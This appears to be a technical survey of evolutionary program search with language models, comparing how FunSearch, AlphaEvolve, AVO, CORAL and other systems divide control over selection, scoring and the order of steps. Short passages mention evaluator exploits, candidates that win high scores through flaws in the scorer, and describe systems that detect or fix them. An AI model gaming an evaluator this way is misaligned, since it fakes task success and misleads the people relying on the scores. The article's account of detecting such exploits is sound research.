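# Fixed pipelines and self-directed agents in evolutionary search with language models: who controls selection, scoring and the order of steps

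## The search loop and the decisions in it

Evolutionary search tries to solve a problem by making many attempts, scoring each one automatically, and building new attempts from the better earlier ones. It suits problems where answers are easy to check but good ones are hard to find, such as packing shapes tightly or making a piece of code run faster. When a language model writes the attempts, they are usually computer programs. A candidate is a program that the search has produced and can score. The evaluator is a separate program that runs a candidate, checks that its output is valid and returns a score. The archive, which many papers call the population, stores earlier candidates with their scores. In each round, the search picks one or more earlier candidates as parents, makes a changed version, scores it and stores the result. A run may repeat this thousands of times.

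The method is decades older than language models. In genetic programming, the branch of the field that evolves programs, the search makes random edits from a list of permitted operations, and someone has to write that list. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe why this is a burden: a good list depends on the problem, and writing one takes knowledge of the problem or even of its likely solution. Their system, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, has a language model write the new version instead. The model has absorbed common patterns from a huge amount of human code, and it can also use whatever the prompt contains, so its changes are better than random ones. (They were not the first to pair a model with automatic scoring, and they credit earlier work for that. What was new was using the pair on open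 mathematical problems.)

The FunSearch paper makes modest claims for the model, describing it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". Its results took on the order of a million samples. On its hardest problem, finding a large set of eight-dimensional vectors that contains no three in a line, only 4 of 140 runs reached the new record of 512 vectors. The search therefore depends heavily on the evaluator, which weeds out the failures, and on the loop that feeds the better programs back to the model. Stronger models reduce this dependence somewhat. FunSearch's successor, presented in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), needs thousands of samples rather than millions and evolves hundreds of lines of code rather than ten or twenty.

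FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are fixed pipelines, in which code that people wrote before the run picks the parents, calls the model, runs the evaluator and stores the result. The model only writes candidates. Several 2026 systems instead use a self-directed agent, which is a language model with tools that decides what to read, edit and test, and in what order. Researchers don't always use "agent" in this sense. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve a "coding agent", although a short fixed program controls it.

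### Two descriptions of one loop

The most compact notation comes from Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*. AVO, short for Agentic Variation Operators, is an NVIDIA system that speeds up code for graphics chips. Write $P_t$ for the archive after $t$ steps, as a set of pairs $(x_i, f(x_i))$, where $x_i$ is a candidate and $f$ is the scoring function. One step of any evolutionary search is then

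$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Vary}(P_t), \qquad P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}\big(P_t,\ (x_{t+1}, f(x_{t+1}))\big).$$

Vary is the variation operator, which is whatever turns the archive into a new candidate. Update adds the new candidate and its score, and may throw out weak old ones. In a fixed pipeline Vary has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Vary}(P_t) = \mathrm{Generate}(\mathrm{Sample}(P_t)).$$

Sample, the selection rule, determines which earlier candidates the model sees. Generate is the step the model carries out. A pipeline can be quite elaborate and still have this form. Chen and colleagues count LoongFlow and TTT-Discover as such pipelines. In LoongFlow the model plans, writes and then summarises, while TTT-Discover retrains the model during the search. In both, Sample remains an algorithm that the model cannot change.

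AVO replaces the whole of Vary with a single agent run:

$$\mathrm{Vary}(P_t) = \mathrm{Agent}(P_t, K, f).$$

Here $K$ is reference material, which for AVO's main task includes programming guides, the chip's specifications and the source code of existing implementations. The important difference is that Generate receives only the output of Sample, while Agent receives the whole archive, $K$ and the scoring function $f$. Agent can therefore call $f$ any number of times before it returns $x_{t+1}$.

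This changes the meaning of $t$. In a fixed pipeline, each step is one attempt and one evaluation. AVO tried more than 500 directions during its seven-day main run but added only 40 versions to its archive. Those versions form a lineage, the chain of candidates from the starting program to a given result.

In AVO, the update step stays outside the agent. The system adds a version to the lineage only if it passes the correctness checks and at least matches the best score so far.

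Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, divide the loop differently. CORAL runs one or more long-lived coding agents that share a common memory, and its authors describe each improvement step in four stages:

1. Retrieve: build a working context from the memory.
2. Propose: write a candidate.
3. Evaluate: obtain a score and any other feedback.
4. Update: put the new information into the memory.

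In a fixed search, rules outside the model control retrieval and updating, and the model mainly proposes candidates. CORAL has the same stages, but the agent decides much of what happens in each one and when.

Retrieve corresponds roughly to Sample, and Propose to Generate, so the two accounts mostly agree. Unlike the AVO formulas, CORAL's version shows evaluation as a separate stage, so it makes sense to ask who triggers it. It also shows that the memory can hold more than programs and scores, since CORAL's agents leave each other notes and reusable scripts.

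### Six decisions

Together, the two descriptions cover most of the choices that a person, fixed code or a model must make in any run.

- What does the model see? This is the job of Sample, or Retrieve.
- What happens next? Generate(Sample(...)) fixes the order: read, write once, finish. Agent(...) leaves it open whether reading leads to an edit, a test or more reading.
- When does the evaluator run? It can run automatically after every candidate, or only when the agent calls it.
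- What is kept? This is Update, and it covers failed attempts and notes as well as good programs.
- When does the search stop? Neither notation has a term for this. The step number $t$ just goes up.
- Who writes the evaluator? It enters both descriptions as a given.

Control over selection, scoring or the order of steps does not bring control over the other two, so it helps to follow a single task through the different arrangements.

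### One round of circle packing

A common benchmark in this field is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate can be a program that prints a centre and a radius for each circle. The evaluator runs the program, checks that every circle lies inside the square and that no two overlap, and adds up the radii.

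An easy first candidate puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid, for a total of 2.5. The 26th circle goes into a gap between four of the others, where there is room for a radius of $0.1(\sqrt{2}-1) \approx 0.0414$, bringing the total to 2.5414. AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.6340 to 2.6358, which is less than 0.1 above this easy candidate.

Searches can also get stuck on the grid in practice. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, ran OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on this task with several models. With one model, OpenEvolve's best score was 2.54142, which matches the grid's total to five decimal places, so the search probably never left the grid.

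The first example is AlphaEvolve's loop, with an archive that already holds the grid program and a few rivals. The controller, which is six lines of code, calls the database, which returns a parent and some further programs as inspiration. Here, the parent is the grid and the inspiration is a program that lays the circles out in staggered rows. A second component puts both into a prompt along with their scores. The model responds once, with a set of search-and-replace edits that swap the grid for staggered rows and then enlarge each circle until it touches a neighbour. The controller applies the edits, the evaluator runs the new program, and the database stores the result.

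Suppose a small rounding error in the new code makes two circles overlap slightly. The candidate is then invalid. The model could not run the code, so it could not have noticed the overlap, and the round ends without a second try. FunSearch discards invalid programs, including near misses like this one.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a coding agent runs the search and a database serves as its long-term memory. The paper illustrates this with a 15-circle version of the same task. The agent starts in a folder with a file that describes the task and summarises the database. It can run any read-only query on the database, so it might look up the best candidate for each idea so far and find that scores for the grid and the staggered rows have both levelled off. It then experiments. It might write a small overlap checker, run a new layout,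 find that two circles overlap, correct the rounding and try a different starting position.

These trials are local tests, which run in the agent's own workspace and don't count toward the official number of evaluations. When the agent decides a candidate is good enough, it names the candidate's parents, predicts the score and submits the program. A server runs the real evaluator on a copy of the program, out of the agent's reach, and returns the score and the number of submissions left.

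A "round" is therefore a much bigger unit here. The rounding error that used up a whole round in AlphaEvolve takes the agent a few more lines of work to fix, and only one evaluation is recorded. Agents seem to work this way in practice on this task. Qu and colleagues found that CORAL's agents tested locally before every one of their official circle-packing attempts, though there were fewer than 30 of those. When systems are compared by number of evaluations, the same count can therefore represent different amounts of work.

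Two other systems hand over only part of the control. In Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a fixed rule picks the parent before a coding agent starts. If the rule picks the grid program, the agent begins from a working copy of it. The agent can look up other programs in the database, and it can edit and test freely. Once it finishes, the harness (the code around the model) scores the result. A second agent then looks for an evaluator exploit, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the task.

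In each round of *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), as in AlphaEvolve, a model writes a candidate from whatever the current selection rule shows it. But when fixed code detects too little improvement over a stretch of rounds, a model rewrites the selection rule. If the old rule kept returning to the grid, for example, the new one can favour other parents.

### Who decides what

People supply the evaluator in all seven systems, including the agent systems. AlphaEvolve's users must provide the scoring function, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of work with AlphaEvolve, lists the evaluator as something the user typically provides. Chen and colleagues write that moving AVO to a new task requires only a correctness and performance benchmark. That benchmark, however, defines what counts as success. Qu and colleagues list a reasonably well-specified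 evaluator among CORAL's assumptions, and note that many important problems lack one. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work rewarded exploits, and fixed these themselves.

So even in the most autonomous of these systems, the agent does not control the whole loop. Farahbakhsh and colleagues' phrase, letting the model "own the search", is more accurate, because the agent does choose what to read, what to try and when to ask for a score. But it does not choose what the score measures, people set the outer limits on time, money or number of candidates, and fixed code still does much of the record-keeping. The decisions that have moved from fixed code to the agent are mostly in the first three columns of the table below, where "fixed code" means code that people wrote before the run.

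| System | What the model sees | What happens next | When the evaluator runs | What is kept | When to stop | Who writes the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Fixed code | Fixed code | Fixed code, on every new program | Fixed code, which drops invalid programs | People | People |
| AlphaEvolve | Fixed code; a model can add instructions to the prompt | Fixed code | Fixed code, sometimes in stages of rising difficulty | Fixed code | People, through a computing budget | People |
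| EvoX | A selection rule that a model rewrites after a stall | Fixed code | Fixed code, on every new candidate | Fixed code, which keeps every scored candidate | People, through a number of evaluations | People |
| Vesper | Fixed code picks the parent; the agent can look up other programs | The agent, within its session | The agent for its own tests; fixed code for the official score | Fixed code, after a second agent checks for exploits | People, through a token budget | People |
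| AVO | The agent | The agent; a supervisor redirects it after a stall | The agent | A fixed rule: correct, and no worse than the best so far | People, through a time limit | People |
| CORAL | The agent | The agent, with automatic reminders | The agent | Fixed code logs every official attempt; agents add notes and scripts | People, through a time limit on most tasks | People |
| AgentDiscover | The agent, after a fixed briefing | The agent, with a steering message after each submission | The agent | A server logs every submission; the agent adds ideas and lessons | The agent can end a session early; people cap submissions and spending | People |

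## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve fix every step except writing the candidate

In AlphaEvolve's fixed loop, the model writes much more code than in FunSearch's and receives much more information to work from. FunSearch is easier to follow because Romera-Paredes and colleagues published pseudocode for all of it. Google DeepMind has said less about AlphaEvolve, particularly about how its archive works.

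### What people write before a FunSearch run

A FunSearch user supplies an evaluator and a starting program. Most of the starting program is a skeleton of code that stays the same for the whole run, and the model rewrites only one function inside it.

One example is the cap set problem, the source of the 512-vector record. A cap set is a collection of vectors, with every entry 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. The skeleton builds one greedily. It starts with an empty set, uses a function called `priority` to give every possible vector a number, and then keeps adding the highest-numbered vector that doesn't complete a line with two already in the set. The model rewrites only `priority`, which at first gives every vector the same number.

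As long as the new `priority` function runs and returns numbers, the skeleton produces a legal cap set, though perhaps a small one, so even a bad idea usually gets a score that the search can compare with others. Romera-Paredes and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed skeleton may keep the search from finding some good programs, but they found that it improved results overall. Without it, the model also has to recreate familiar code, where any mistake can break the whole program.

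The starting program also affects the kind of changes the model makes. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) uses FunSearch to look for inputs on which standard methods perform badly. When the researchers varied the starting program for a bin-packing task, FunSearch changed only fixed numbers and added no new loops or mathematical functions. They concluded that the starting program needs to have a suitable structure already.

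### How FunSearch picks parents

FunSearch divides its archive into islands, which are sub-populations that evolve separately. There are ten by default, and each begins with a copy of the starting program. To build a prompt, the code picks an island uniformly at random and takes two programs from it. The model's response goes into the same island.

Inside an island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters by their scores on each test input. For example, if the evaluator runs every program in three, four and five dimensions, all programs that produce cap sets of 9, 18 and 40 vectors belong to one cluster, however different their code looks. This helps to preserve variety, since a hundred reworded copies of one program share a single cluster and don't crowd out other programs. Clustering doesn't remove the copies, though. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (2025), which applies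 FunSearch to codes that survive the loss of some symbols, adds a step that deletes duplicates, because without it the search found no programs that matched the conjectured best code sizes.

The code chooses a cluster first. If cluster $i$ has overall score $s_i$ (the mean over the test inputs, for instance), its probability is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right).$$

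The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. It is separate from the language model's temperature, which controls how random its text is. $n$ is the number of programs on the island so far, and people set the constants $T_0$ and $N$ before the run.

For an invented example, take an island with three clusters that score 10, 11 and 12. The chances of drawing each are:

| Cluster score | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.1$ |
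|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 2% | practically 0 |
| 11 | 24% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 12 | 67% | 87% | more than 99.99% |

At temperature 1 the weights are $e^{10}$, $e^{11}$ and $e^{12}$, so each extra point multiplies a cluster's weight by $e$, about 2.7. At temperature 0.5 each point multiplies it by $e^2$, about 7.4.

With $T_0 = 1$ and $N = 30{,}000$, an island would start in the first column, reach the second after 15,000 programs, and be in the third by 27,000. At 30,000 the temperature jumps back to 1, and the weaker clusters are again more likely to be selected. The search therefore alternates between trying many kinds of program (exploration) and refining the best ones (exploitation).

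Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so scores of 510, 511 and 512 would give exactly the same table. The units of the score matter a lot because they determine the size of those differences. FunSearch's default $T_0$ is 0.1, so if the score counts whole vectors, even a new island will nearly always draw its best cluster first. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a lead of 0.01 at the same temperature raises a cluster's chances by only about 10%. The pseudocode seems to draw a prompt's two programs from different clusters, in which case a runner-up gets into the prompt even when the temperature is very low.

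Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch leans towards shorter programs. Writing $L_i$ for a program's length in characters, the rule that Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe amounts to a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max}}\right).$$

The formula printed by Romera-Paredes and colleagues uses negative lengths, which taken literally would favour longer programs, but the text makes clear that shorter ones should be favoured. The effect is mild. If a cluster holds one program of 400 characters and one of 800, the shorter one has a 62% chance of being chosen. They nevertheless think this preference is key to FunSearch's success on very large problems, because the structured objects mathematicians look for often have short descriptions.

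### From prompt to score

FunSearch sorts the two chosen programs by score, renames the weaker one `priority_v0` and the stronger one `priority_v1`, and puts both into the prompt. It then adds the first line of a function called `priority_v2` and leaves the body for the model to write. The prompt builder receives the programs but not their scores, so the version numbers are the only way the model can tell which one scored higher. By default, FunSearch draws four completions from each prompt.

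FunSearch originally used Codey, a coding model that Google built on PaLM 2. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose it for speed over quality and did not train it further on their problems.

Each completion goes to an evaluator, which runs it in a sandbox with no internet access, a memory limit and a default time limit of 30 seconds per test input. The evaluator also rejects any function that calls an earlier version, because `priority_v2` could otherwise pass its input to `priority_v1` and get the same score. Programs that pass these checks go into the archive.

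Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best score and wipes the bottom half. It restarts each wiped island with a single program, the best one from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare islands to small experiments running in parallel. An experiment can get stuck with programs that no small change will improve, and the reset ends it and gives its share of the computing to a more promising one.

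The reset affects the temperature because a wiped island's program count returns to zero. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that repeating one of their experiments requires generating two million programs over two days. Spread over ten islands, that is at most about 17,000 programs per island between resets. With the default $N$ of 30,000, a freshly wiped island would still be at nearly half its starting temperature when the next reset arrived, so only islands that survive would go through the full temperature cycle.

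### Which parts of FunSearch matter

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on a related problem, the search for a large "admissible set", which is an ingredient for building big cap sets. A complete solution has 3,003 vectors. They ran each version five times:

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per prompt, not two | 1 of 5 |
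| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs per version, the difference between two successes and one or none is weak evidence. Average set size is more informative, and the full system found larger sets on average than every other version. The average fell particularly far without the skeleton or without evolution. The single-island version still found large sets, so separate islands seem helpful but less essential.

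They also replaced the language model with random edits from a hand-written list. After more than 50 million programs, no run got within 240 vectors of the complete set. The team had put a lot of effort into tuning the edits and kept finding operations they had forgotten to include. Still, the random edits did better than the team had expected, which they took as evidence that the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute a good deal to the results.

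In 2023, besides finding the 512-vector cap set, FunSearch raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity, a measure of how fast cap sets can grow with dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. It also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On the largest test, with 100,000 items, the best rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% more for the usual "best fit" rule.

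The capacity result depended on researchers intervening between runs. On its own, FunSearch first reached 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically in groups of three, and rewrote the skeleton so that the next search would consider only symmetric sets. Searching this much smaller space produced the rest of the gain. The loop could not have made this change, because the model cannot edit the skeleton.

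### What AlphaEvolve lets the model change

AlphaEvolve's users put comment markers around the parts of their code that the system may edit. They can mark several blocks, in any programming language. Everything outside the markers is the skeleton. The starting code has to run, but it can be trivial. Novikov and colleagues mention functions that return a constant.

Users can still place the markers so that no edit can break anything important. When Google used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in its data centres, the editable part was a function that ranks machines for a waiting job. The existing scheduler had already excluded machines that couldn't run the job, so even a terrible ranking would only waste capacity. The greedy loop in the cap set skeleton provides the same kind of protection.

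The prompt holds far more than FunSearch's two programs. Besides the parent, the inspiration programs and their scores, it can include:

- background that people supply, such as equations, code or whole research papers
- the output from running an earlier program
- wording that the system picks at random from alternatives people wrote, for variety
- instructions that a model suggested in an earlier step, which AlphaEvolve stores and evolves in a database of their own.

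For very short programs, users can ask the model for a complete rewrite instead of search-and-replace edits. A reply can also contain reasoning, but because the order of steps is fixed, all of it has to fit into that one reply. In an example from the white paper, the model first writes that an image classifier has too few layers, then gives edits that add some.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve used two models, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives some evidence for mixing models. On one fairly easy problem in analysis, runs with a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as runs with an expensive one. But the expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so the cheap model cost less overall, and it beat the published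 record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model missed the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs with some cheap calls mixed in, possibly because a weaker model produces different ideas.

### Scoring in stages

FunSearch needs an evaluator that finishes within about 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. To avoid running every test on weak candidates, AlphaEvolve's users can arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty. A candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones.

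Suppose the first stage takes one minute and rejects 90% of candidates, and the second takes 100 minutes. Evaluating a candidate then takes an average of $1 + 0.1 \times 100 = 11$ minutes instead of 101. But the search loses any candidate that is mediocre on the easy tests but would have excelled on the hard ones.

An evaluator can return several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising for more than one often helped even when they cared about only one. They suggest this is possibly because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which makes the prompts more varied. Users can also have a separate model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. This model has some influence over the score, but the people who set up the run decide whether to use it and what it grades.

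The search for faster matrix multiplication shows how much can go into a score. Each candidate was a program that searched for multiplication algorithms. The evaluator ran it on several matrix sizes from many random starting points, then recorded the fewest multiplications it found and how often it found them. Among programs that reached the same minimum, those that reached it more often scored higher, so the search could still make progress between records. The evaluator also rounded each algorithm's coefficients to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the algorithm was exact.

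### AlphaEvolve's archive

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's selection rule in one sentence, as an algorithm inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and islands. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into categories and keeps only the best in each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of traits that AlphaEvolve can use for this sorting. Three bands of length and three of complexity would make nine categories. In the circle-packing task, a short, simple program with a total of 2.60 would be kept even when a long, complex one reached 2.63, because the two would be in different categories.

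Islands protect variety by keeping groups of programs apart, so that one good program can't take over everywhere at once. Unlike MAP-Elites, they don't require anyone to choose in advance which kinds of variety to preserve. If the categories chosen for a MAP-Elites grid miss the interesting differences, the grid won't preserve them.

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes an open system, modelled on AlphaEvolve and built for problems in cosmology, that combines islands with a grid. It picks a parent from the islands, then adds examples from three sources: the best program overall, recent high scorers, and programs from nearby grid cells that work differently from the parent. AlphaEvolve may do something similar, but its published description doesn't give enough detail to tell.

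The exact search procedure may not be critical. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open, island-based system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. But the comparison used those published scores rather than new runs with equal budgets, so it can't isolate the effect of the archive.

AlphaEvolve's own tests don't isolate it either. Novikov and colleagues switched off five components on the matrix multiplication task:

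- evolution, so that the model saw the starting program every time
- the background information in the prompt
- the instructions written by a model
- editing of the whole file, leaving only one function (the loss function) open to change
- the stronger model, leaving only a small one.

They also tried the first two on a second task, fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. They report that every component made a significant difference, and show curves from three runs per setting. Removing evolution tests whether building on earlier programs helps at all, but not whether islands, a MAP-Elites grid or a much simpler rule would choose those programs best.

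### What people have used AlphaEvolve for

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, from 2025, was a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the record that had stood for 56 years. A scheduling function it found recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix products, which sped up one part of Gemini's training code by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.

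In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reviewed the system's first year in *How our Gemini-powered coding agent is scaling impact across fields*. By then, Google was routinely using AlphaEvolve to help design its own AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, reduced errors in a DNA-sequencing tool by 30%, and found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for customers, and general release followed in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as "legacy" and warns customers that AlphaEvolve needs working code to start from and won't write a program from a plain-language description.

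### What the fixed order makes possible

The encryption work by Gorantala and colleagues illustrates the advantages of a fixed pipeline. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is very slow. The researchers wanted AlphaEvolve to speed up existing code for Google's chips, and a mistake in the new code could corrupt results or weaken the encryption.

Every candidate had to pass the same checks before its speed counted. It had to compile and give correct answers on the tests. For one of the two encryption schemes, this meant encrypting random inputs, computing on them, decrypting the result and comparing it with the expected answer. If a candidate changed the encryption settings, the evaluator also had to confirm that they still met a standard level of security. The model had no say in whether or when these checks ran. It couldn't skip them on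 a change that looked harmless, as a hurried programmer might. (This protects only against the errors that the checks can detect, and a person still reviewed the best program before it went into the library.)

Within 24 hours, AlphaEvolve cut the running time of a central operation in that scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4. Most of the gain came from three changes. AlphaEvolve restructured a loop to process eight steps at a time, split a large block of data in two so that loading could overlap with computing, and removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats. Removing the conversion nearly halved the running time on its own.

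A fixed order also makes it simple to run many copies of the loop. No call depends on an ongoing conversation, so a free worker can take the next prompt from the archive regardless of what the others are doing. Gorantala and colleagues used 100 chips at once. FunSearch typically ran 15 copies of the model alongside 150 evaluators, which kept the estimated cost of a two-million-program experiment between $800 and $1,400. The experiments in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* used between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The runs with 20 beat the published record much sooner but needed more model calls in total, likely because parallel workers often start before they can use each other's results.

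The last advantage is that the input to every call is known. Code that anyone on the team can read assembles it from particular programs in the archive, a template and some random choices. If the search goes wrong, people can inspect the exact input that produced a given candidate. Li and colleagues also argue that evolutionary search explores independent ideas systematically and then combines them, whereas an agent might get stuck on one. They give this as their reason for the design but did not measure it.

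### What the fixed order rules out

The model can't look anything up, run anything or revise its candidate in response to a result between receiving the prompt and returning the candidate. Designers can make up for some of this only by anticipating what the model will need.

Looking things up is the easiest ability to replace. People can put papers and hardware manuals into the prompt, and the ablations suggest that this background helps. They can also have the evaluator collect information. In the encryption work, it recorded how each candidate used the chip's memory and processing units, and AlphaEvolve included those measurements in later prompts. The measurements showed where the time was going, but they reached the model one round late and covered only what people had decided to collect. The model could not look up anything else partway through an edit.

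The ban on testing does more harm when the candidate is long. A ten-line `priority` function is often right the first time, but an edit to several parts of a large program can fail in more ways. A small error can then waste an otherwise good idea, as in the circle-packing example.

AlphaEvolve gets around this in many mathematical problems by evolving programs that search for a solution rather than state one directly. The evaluator gives each search program a fixed time, 1,000 seconds in one set-up, and the best solution found so far as a starting point. The program might try millions of possibilities and keep the best. This lets the candidate do the trial and error that the model can't, without further model calls. But the model can't observe the search while it runs or redirect it if it becomes unproductive.

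Without revision, any improvement that takes several steps has to pass through the archive one step at a time. The matrix multiplication program that Novikov and colleagues show took 15 successive edits. Each intermediate version had to be valid and score well enough for the selection rule to pick it again. Two changes that help only in combination are hard to find this way, unless the model happens to make both in one reply. The archive can keep weaker but unusual programs, which reduces this problem, but that doesn't help if an intermediate version doesn't run.

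Li and colleagues noticed that a model often proposes a good method with a badly chosen number in it, such as a threshold that is far too high, and the evaluator then rejects the method because of the number. They added another fixed step to address this. When a candidate introduces a new number, their code can try several values, perhaps ten, before it records a score. In the simplest version, it then keeps the best value for all later generations. If a later change to the program requires a different value, the model has to delete the number and introduce it again in a new candidate.

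## Choosing which earlier programs to build on

The simplest selection rule, greedy selection, is to always build on the best program found so far. This avoids building on weak programs, but it can keep a circle-packing run stuck on the five-by-five grid, because every new attempt starts there. FunSearch's clusters and AlphaEvolve's mix of islands and categories make the search sometimes start from other programs. Other systems use different rules, let the rule change during the run, or let an agent choose.

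### Tree search with an exploration bonus

Every candidate except the starting program has a parent, so an archive forms a family tree. TTT-Discover uses the tree to choose what to build on next. A program gets credit for the best score anywhere among its descendants, plus a bonus that shrinks each time the search builds on it. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, write the rule as

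$$p_t = \arg\max_x \left[\, Q_t(x) + c\,P_t(x)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+t}}{1+N_t(x)} \,\right].$$

Here $p_t$ is the parent that the rule picks after $t$ steps. $Q_t(x)$ is the best score among program $x$ and all its descendants, and $N_t(x)$ is the number of times the search has already built on $x$. $P_t(x)$ is the rank weight of $x$ divided by the sum of all the rank weights. In an archive of $n$ programs, the best has a rank weight of $n$, the next $n-1$, and so on down to 1. People set the constant $c$ before the run, and a larger value means more exploration.

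Suppose a circle-packing run has taken eight steps, each adding one program, so the archive holds nine. The search has built on the starting program three times and on one of its children, now the top-ranked program, five times. The starting program now ranks fifth.

| Program | Own score | Best in its family ($Q$) | Times built on ($N$) | Total, $c = 1$ | Total, $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
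| Leader | 2.60 | 2.60 | 5 | 2.700 | 2.610 |
| Runner-up | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 3.033 | 2.553 |
| Starting program | 2.40 | 2.60 | 3 | 2.683 | 2.608 |
| Last place | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 2.267 | 2.207 |

With $c = 1$ the rule picks the runner-up, which the search has never tried to improve, and with $c = 0.1$ it picks the leader. The starting program has a low score, but its values in both columns are close to the leader's because the leader descends from it. As with FunSearch's temperature, a sensible value of $c$ depends on the units of the score.

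Tree search in other fields usually averages the results below a node. TTT-Discover takes the maximum, which makes sense when the goal is to find one excellent program. It also picks several parents at each step.

There is some evidence that a candidate's own score is a poor guide to its potential. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which used AI agents as candidates, took four pools of four parents and developed each parent three times with the same procedure. In every pool, the offspring that improved most on average came from a parent other than the highest scorer. But four pools is a very small sample, and a weak parent has more room to improve, so its offspring can gain a lot and still score lower than a strong parent's offspring.

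### Thirty fixed harnesses on equal budgets

Researchers usually test a selection rule as part of a complete system, often with only three runs, so luck can easily decide the comparison. Gupta and colleagues instead took apart two systems, OpenEvolve and the search part of TTT-Discover (without retraining the model), and rebuilt them one component at a time. This produced 30 fixed harnesses, which they ran on 12 combinations of four models and three problems. The models wrote more than 3.1 million outputs in total.

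One problem was to pack 26 circles. Another, the Heilbronn triangle problem, was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The last was to construct a function that does well on an inequality from analysis.

Both rebuilds began with the greedy rule. At each step the model wrote $N$ new versions of the best program so far, and the evaluator scored all of them. Gupta and colleagues call this baseline Sequential Best-of-N. Runs with the two smallest models had 100 steps of 16 versions each, and runs with the larger models had 40 steps of eight or four. Every other harness received the same number of outputs from the same model but could divide them differently.

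On the way to OpenEvolve, the researchers made these changes in turn:

1. Pick the parent from the top $K$ programs, not just the best one.
2. With probability $\varepsilon$, pick it from the entire history.
3. Write fewer versions per step and take more steps.
4. Add other programs to the prompt for inspiration, with MAP-Elites to keep them varied.
5. Split the archive into islands.

During its development, TTT-Discover added credit for a program's descendants together with an exploration bonus, then weighting by rank, then more steps, and then several parents per step.

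They ran each harness five times on each combination and kept the best of the five scores. To find out how good the baseline's best of five usually is, they ran the baseline 100 times for each combination with a small model and 30 times for each with a larger one. They then drew five of those runs at random, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often the best of the five equalled or beat the harness's best score.

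A separate test measured how often a harness would beat a random draw of baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 combinations. The researchers shuffled harness and baseline scores to estimate how often luck alone would produce an equally good record. With 30 harnesses tested, some could do well by chance, so the researchers also applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests.

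No harness passed. The one that did best used a rule that is greedy 80% of the time and otherwise picks any earlier program at random. It won on a majority of combinations in 91.4% of draws, with a p-value of 0.023 before correction and 0.678 after. The complete OpenEvolve recipe did worst, winning on a majority of combinations in 3.3% of draws.

Results on single combinations were also uneven. Widening the choice to the top 10, 20 or 30 programs produced no significant gain on any of them. Occasional random picks helped the smallest model at circle packing and both larger models on the Heilbronn problem, but lowered scores on the other combinations. In the tree-search family, most of the benefit came from the exploration bonus, and the later additions sometimes cancelled that benefit. The full OpenEvolve versions did significantly better than the baseline on only one combination.

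This is good evidence against treating any of these recipes as a safe default. It is weaker evidence that they are equally good, because a test with five runs per combination and a strict correction would miss a modest advantage. The test also checked only for improvements, so OpenEvolve's last place doesn't prove that its extra parts do harm.

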